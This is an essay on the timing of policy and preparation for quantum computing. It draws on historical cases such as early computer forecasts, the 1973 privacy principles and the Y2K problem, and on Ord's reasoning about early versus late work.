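In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, Greenberger (1964) expected companies to sell computing much as power stations sell electricity, and thought the service might be as common as the telephone by 2000. Many of the uses he described now exist. He predicted that people would pay with cards that updated their bank balance immediately, shop from a terminal at home and consult electronic libraries. He also expected computers to run the stock exchange and insurers to set a separate price for each customer.

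Greenberger was much less successful at predicting the form computing would take. He expected most of it to happen in large central machines. Because these and their software would cost so much, he thought a regulated monopoly might be the best arrangement, and that otherwise one or two giant companies would probably dominate. He knew computing was getting cheaper, but did not foresee that it would become cheap enough for people to own a computer. The internet later moved much of the work back to large data centres, so his forecast looks better today than it would have in 1985.

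He also misjudged some of the harms. He thought electronic payment would put thieves out of work, and that although some might turn to fraudulent accounting, computers could monitor themselves for fraud. He welcomed the automatic recording of what people buy as a great help to researchers.

Greenberger's essay is evidence that people can sometimes foresee a technology's uses decades ahead. A government that had read it could have started thinking about electronic payments in 1964. But if it had also set up a national computing monopoly, it might have delayed the personal computer or kept it out of people's homes. The essay is also a favourable example, since people tend to remember the forecasters who were right. And Greenberger had much more evidence than a quantum forecaster has now. By his count, American organisations were already using more than 20,000 computers, and businesses had been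 buying them for a decade.

Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, was already thinking about how to regulate the industry. In *The Coming Computer Utility*, Baran (1967) wanted free exchange between different systems, professional licensing standards to help protect privacy, and an end to a rule that favoured large companies. A large company could combine its own traffic on one expensive communications line, but it was illegal for several small companies to share one. A year later, in *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility*, Baran (1968) suggested that the federal government consider licensing the people who ran the systems.

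Licensing would have made sense for a few hundred computing centres but would have been unworkable once millions of people owned computers. Baran's complaint about shared lines didn't depend on how the industry developed, because the rule was already doing harm.

### Early work that lasted

The best-known success from this period is the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which an advisory committee to the US government produced in 1973. The committee proposed five principles for any organisation that keeps computer records about people:

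- It must not keep the existence of the records secret.
- People must be able to find out what the records contain and how the organisation uses them.
- People must be able to stop it from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People must be able to correct mistakes.
- It must make sure that the data are reliable enough for their purpose, and guard against misuse.

These principles strongly influenced the US Privacy Act of 1974, according to CaveBear's *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*. Gellman's *Fair Information Practices* (2025) reports that they still underlie many countries' privacy laws. They have lasted partly because none depends on a particular kind of machine. For example, a rule that lets people correct their records works as well for a phone app as for a mainframe.

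When the committee first met in 1972, however, government agencies and credit bureaus already kept records on computers. Probably most of its members saw no urgent problem at first. The committee heard from more than 100 witnesses, and its members changed their minds because of evidence about systems already in use. Nobody can yet collect such evidence about the commercial use of quantum computers.

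The results were also mixed. Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, considers the principles substantially inadequate, at least as governments have implemented them. The committee had much less success in trying to stop the Social Security number from becoming a universal identifier. Gellman (2014), in *Willis Ware's Lasting Contribution to Privacy*, calls the 1973 report by the committee Ware chaired an exception to the rule that advisory reports have little influence. Because the report was an exception, it shows only that early work can last.

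### What neglect cost

The Millennium Bug, or Year 2000 problem, is the standard example of preparing too late. Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s stored years as two digits because memory was expensive. A program that later calculated the length of a loan from 1998 to 2005 would subtract 98 from 05 and get −93 years instead of 7.

A remedy existed by the late 1950s, when the programmer Bob Bemer created a way to store four-digit years for a group of Mormons researching their ancestors, according to Time's *The History and the Hype*. Other programmers ignored it, and IBM used two digits in its System/360 computers, which became the industry standard. Bemer published warnings in 1971 and 1979. Time also reports that the Pentagon promised around 1974 to adopt dates that included the century, but did not do so.

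As memory became cheaper, the original reason for two-digit years disappeared, but new systems still had to exchange data with old ones. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* also attributes the problem to managers, who found the repairs hard to justify to shareholders and easy to postpone. Programmers had assumed that their software would be out of use long before 2000.

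Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, estimated the cost of American Y2K repairs at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident. They judged that most of this spending displaced consumption and more productive investment, because the economy was close to full employment. But some of the money paid for new equipment that organisations would have bought later anyway.

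It doesn't follow that everyone should have acted on Bemer's first warning. At an interest rate of 5% above inflation, $25 billion invested in 1971 would have grown to about $100 billion by 1999. Switching to four digits in 1971 would have saved money only if it had cost less than about $25 billion in 1999 prices, including the extra memory. It probably would have cost less, because there were far fewer programs to change, but the saving would have been smaller than it appears from the final bill.

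Some of the $100 billion may also have been unnecessary. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath*, the Senate committee called the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising", because many countries had seemed badly prepared. One of its explanations was that observers had underestimated how many repairs people made in the last two months of 1999.

Bemer only had to know that programs would still be handling dates in 2000. Unlike the imaginary commission of 1950, he didn't need to know what computers would look like or how people would use them. Replacing encryption is much more like his problem than like preparing for the personal computer, although nobody knows when the encryption will fail.

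### Is quantum computing in its 1940s?

Peter Shor, who discovered the algorithm that breaks RSA, thinks the field is at an even earlier stage than the one described in the argument. "We're not even in the 1950s," he told The New Quantum Era in 2025. "We're in the 1930s and '40s." He explained that people discovered the early algorithms for ordinary computers by experimenting on real machines. Quantum computers aren't yet good enough for that, so theorists still work mostly without experiments.

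This is a good reason to expect surprises. If researchers find new algorithms once they can test them on large machines, the most important uses may be missing from today's lists. Scott Aaronson said in The Quantum Insider's *Podcast with Scott Aaronson* (2026) that nobody can predict breakthroughs in algorithms, and that "we had no right to expect" the ones we have. Applications can also take decades to follow a discovery. The Monte Carlo method, a way of calculating with random samples, dates from the 1940s, but according to The New Quantum Era, nobody used it to choose investments until thirty years later.

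Shor was describing how people discover algorithms, so we can't use his remark to predict a date. Home computers arrived about thirty years after the 1940s, but that doesn't mean useful quantum computers will arrive in the 2050s.

Shor's own algorithm is the main exception to his remark. According to *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm* (Zierler, 2025), quantum computers were purely theoretical in 1994, and many people considered the field a backwater with no practical applications. Shor nevertheless worked out what a large one could do to public-key cryptography, and his result still holds. Similarly, one of the first electronic computing machines, Britain's Colossus, began helping to break German military messages in 1944. People at the time couldn't have predicted the office computer, but they already knew that such machines could break codes.

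### Two kinds of preparation

Several writers treat encryption as more urgent than other reasons to prepare for quantum computers. Loukides (2022), in *Quantum Computing without the Hype*, calls it "silly" to tell companies that they must invest in quantum computing now or fall hopelessly behind, because so few quantum algorithms exist. But he advises them to prepare for post-quantum cryptography. He thought a code-breaking machine was 10 to 20 years away, but that replacing existing cryptography could take just as long. MIT's *Quantum computing reality check* also tells businesses to switch their cryptography now, although experts expect commercial applications to be at least a decade away.

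The argument from the personal computer applied to encryption for a while. The threat became specific in 1994, but anyone who acted early might have chosen a scheme such as Rainbow, which was later broken. Knowing about a problem isn't enough to justify a large investment if nobody has a reliable solution. Since 2024, organisations have had standards to adopt.

People know much less about the problem or the solution for jobs and industry. Knowledge at Wharton's *Quantum supremacy doesn't matter* says every company should start preparing now because quantum computers look at every possibility at once and go directly to the answer. This is the popular misconception about how they work, and a company that believed it might hire a team to plan its delivery routes on a quantum computer for no known benefit.

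Governments have committed larger sums. The United States has invested tens of billions of dollars in quantum computing, Crease writes in *Why was so much spent on quantum computers before they even existed?*, an interview with the historian Susannah Glickman. She attributes the spending partly to extraordinary claims about future uses and partly to the belief that falling behind in a new technology puts a country's security at risk. Electronic Specifier's *Preparing for the inevitability of quantum* reports that Britain has announced a programme worth up to £2 billion and committed to building large-scale quantum computers by the early 2030s.

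Such programmes may make sense as research, because machines have to exist before people can discover what they are good for. They are riskier as industrial policy. Inglesant, Ten Holter and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the wheel?*, recall Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which was meant to produce a new type of computer for artificial intelligence. Americans feared that Japan would dominate the world's technology, and other countries started rival programmes. None of the programmes achieved its broader aims. In the same decade, manufacturers imagined robots as direct replacements for manual workers, which made it harder to see where they would be useful.

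### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until the uses are clear can make a technology harder to control. In 1980 David Collingridge pointed out that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, but its harmful effects are then hard to foresee. By the time people understand them, the technology is often so widespread that changing it is difficult and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma.

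Invented figures can illustrate how the chance of choosing the right rule affects when to act. Suppose officials who write a rule for a new technology today have a 10% chance of choosing the right one, and this chance rises to 90% over twenty years. During the same period, the share of the harm that a good rule can still prevent falls from 100% to 10%. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of the harm that officials can expect to prevent. The last column shows this share if they have a 90% chance of choosing correctly from the start.

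| When officials act | Chance of choosing the right rule | Harm a good rule can still prevent | Expected share prevented | Expected share if the remedy is already clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| In 10 years | 50% | 55% | 28% | 50% |
| In 20 years | 90% | 10% | 9% | 9% |

It is best to act neither very early nor very late when the right rule is unclear, but once the remedy is clear, any delay makes the outcome worse. Encryption is now close to the point where the remedy is clear. Most other questions about quantum computing are closer to the unclear case, but nobody knows how quickly that will change.

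The dilemma doesn't explain every failure, either. Someone identified the problem with two-digit years and its solution while change was still fairly cheap, but almost nobody acted. EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* attributes this to the year 2000 seeming too far away to worry about.

### The case for governing quantum technology early

Several researchers want to shape quantum computing before it becomes widespread. The World Economic Forum's *The 'second quantum revolution' is coming* (2021) argues that it is still early enough to deal with the challenges. That year, Scientific American published a warning that an elite group of people or countries could end up controlling the technology.

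Ten Holter and colleagues develop this concern about access. They expect rich Western countries, China and the largest technology companies to get stable quantum computers first, and they fear that existing inequalities will grow. For comparison, they report that 82% of people in the United States had smartphones, but only 18% of people in Pakistan did. They propose an international effort by governments to ensure fair access, agreements between governments and large technology companies, and joint research on the ethics of quantum computing.

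Inglesant and colleagues tried a method called responsible innovation at a large British research project. Researchers who use this method try to anticipate the effects of their work, question their own assumptions, talk to the public and change direction if necessary. Inglesant's team interviewed the project's researchers and directors and held workshops. The team regards post-quantum cryptography as an unofficial example of the method, because cryptographers foresaw a harm and began working to prevent it.

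Cryptographers could start with a theorem about what a quantum computer would do, but people who study its effects on society have to guess what the machine will be able to do and then how people will respond. Inglesant and colleagues admit that this makes their forecasts "doubly fictional". They also found it hard to involve the public. In a 2017 consultation, most participants knew the word "quantum" but few understood how it might apply to technology.

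Early warnings about quantum computing's effects on society have also tended to assume fast progress. Ten Holter and colleagues thought in 2022 that quantum computers might start to become useful within three years. The World Economic Forum expected quantum technologies to affect healthcare, defence and cybersecurity "very soon". Five years later, quantum computing has clearly changed only cybersecurity, even though no working code-breaking machine exists.

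A rule about access could also focus on the wrong thing. If people mostly use quantum computers over the internet, a country may not need its own machine, but it will need people with the skills to use one. Ten Holter and colleagues recognise this, and add that even open systems can end up controlled by a few organisations. Engineers built the internet on open standards, but a few companies came to dominate it.

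The best reply to these objections is that governments are already making decisions about the technology. They fund it, control exports and screen foreign investment to protect national security. These policies affect who will have access, so waiting until the uses are clear would mean accepting decisions made mainly for military and economic reasons. This justifies paying attention to access now, though it doesn't show that anyone knows what a fair agreement should contain.

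In *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology*, Meckel, Hacker and colleagues (2025) try to avoid fixed rules altogether. They distinguish uncertainty about quantum physics, about what the machines will be able to do, and about the effects on society. They imagine a "Quantum Risk Simulator", software that would estimate the probability of various harms and update the estimates as new research appeared. Officials could adjust their policies without deciding in advance which uses were dangerous.

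Regular updating makes sense because the estimates for breaking RSA-2048 have changed so quickly. A simulator can use resource estimates and error rates to forecast code-breaking, but nothing comparable exists for forecasting how many chemists will lose their jobs. Meckel and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could create a false sense of security, and suggest regular reviews and an oversight board. They also base their approach partly on a comparison with quantum mechanics, in which uncertainty is part of nature. That comparison adds little, because the randomness of a quantum measurement has nothing to do with whether a government can foresee unemployment.

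### Which work should come first?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord offers a more practical way to divide early work from late work. He was writing about threats to humanity's survival, but most of his reasoning applies to any distant problem.

The main reason to wait is that the further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and how to solve it. Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone who works on the problem now may choose the wrong part of it, or do something that would have happened anyway. Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

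Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Ord includes changing the direction of a larger effort, because an early correction prevents more wasted work, and education and other lasting improvements in people's abilities, because people can then use them for longer. Early work can also attract more people and money. Ord suggests that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later.

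Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth, where a task has many steps that must happen in order. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many workers they hire. He was least sure how much this reason matters, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most. Changing encryption takes much longer because standards, protocols, product tests and installation have to follow one another, and extra money in the final year can't replace the earlier steps.

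The table applies Ord's reasons to several kinds of preparation for quantum computers.

| Work | Reason to start now | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing vulnerable encryption | Many steps have to happen in order | Some algorithms and formats may improve |
| Estimating what a quantum attack requires | The results can redirect much larger efforts | – |
| Teaching more people mathematics, physics and programming | The skills are useful for decades, in many jobs | – |
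| Training a few officials to understand the field | They can judge later proposals and train others | Their knowledge needs regular updating |
| Retraining workers for quantum jobs in a particular industry | – | Nobody knows which industries will need them |
| Writing detailed rules for commercial quantum services | Companies have less to lose from changes | Nobody knows what the services will be |

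Ord adds that specific research is worth doing early if it shows whether a risk is real. Gidney's resource estimates, for example, took a small amount of work but influenced surveys of experts and probably government deadlines. A similar study of whether quantum computers will replace a particular job would be much less informative today, because it would have to assume that someone finds a commercially useful algorithm.

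Of the proposals from Ten Holter and colleagues, international research groups could start now, because their members would gain knowledge and contacts that remain useful whatever form the machines take. A detailed agreement on how companies should share computing time would probably have to change once people knew what the time was worth. In the meantime, a government that pays for a machine could ask for something simpler, such as a right to review the terms of access. Like the principles of 1973, that right would not depend on what the machine turned out to be good for.
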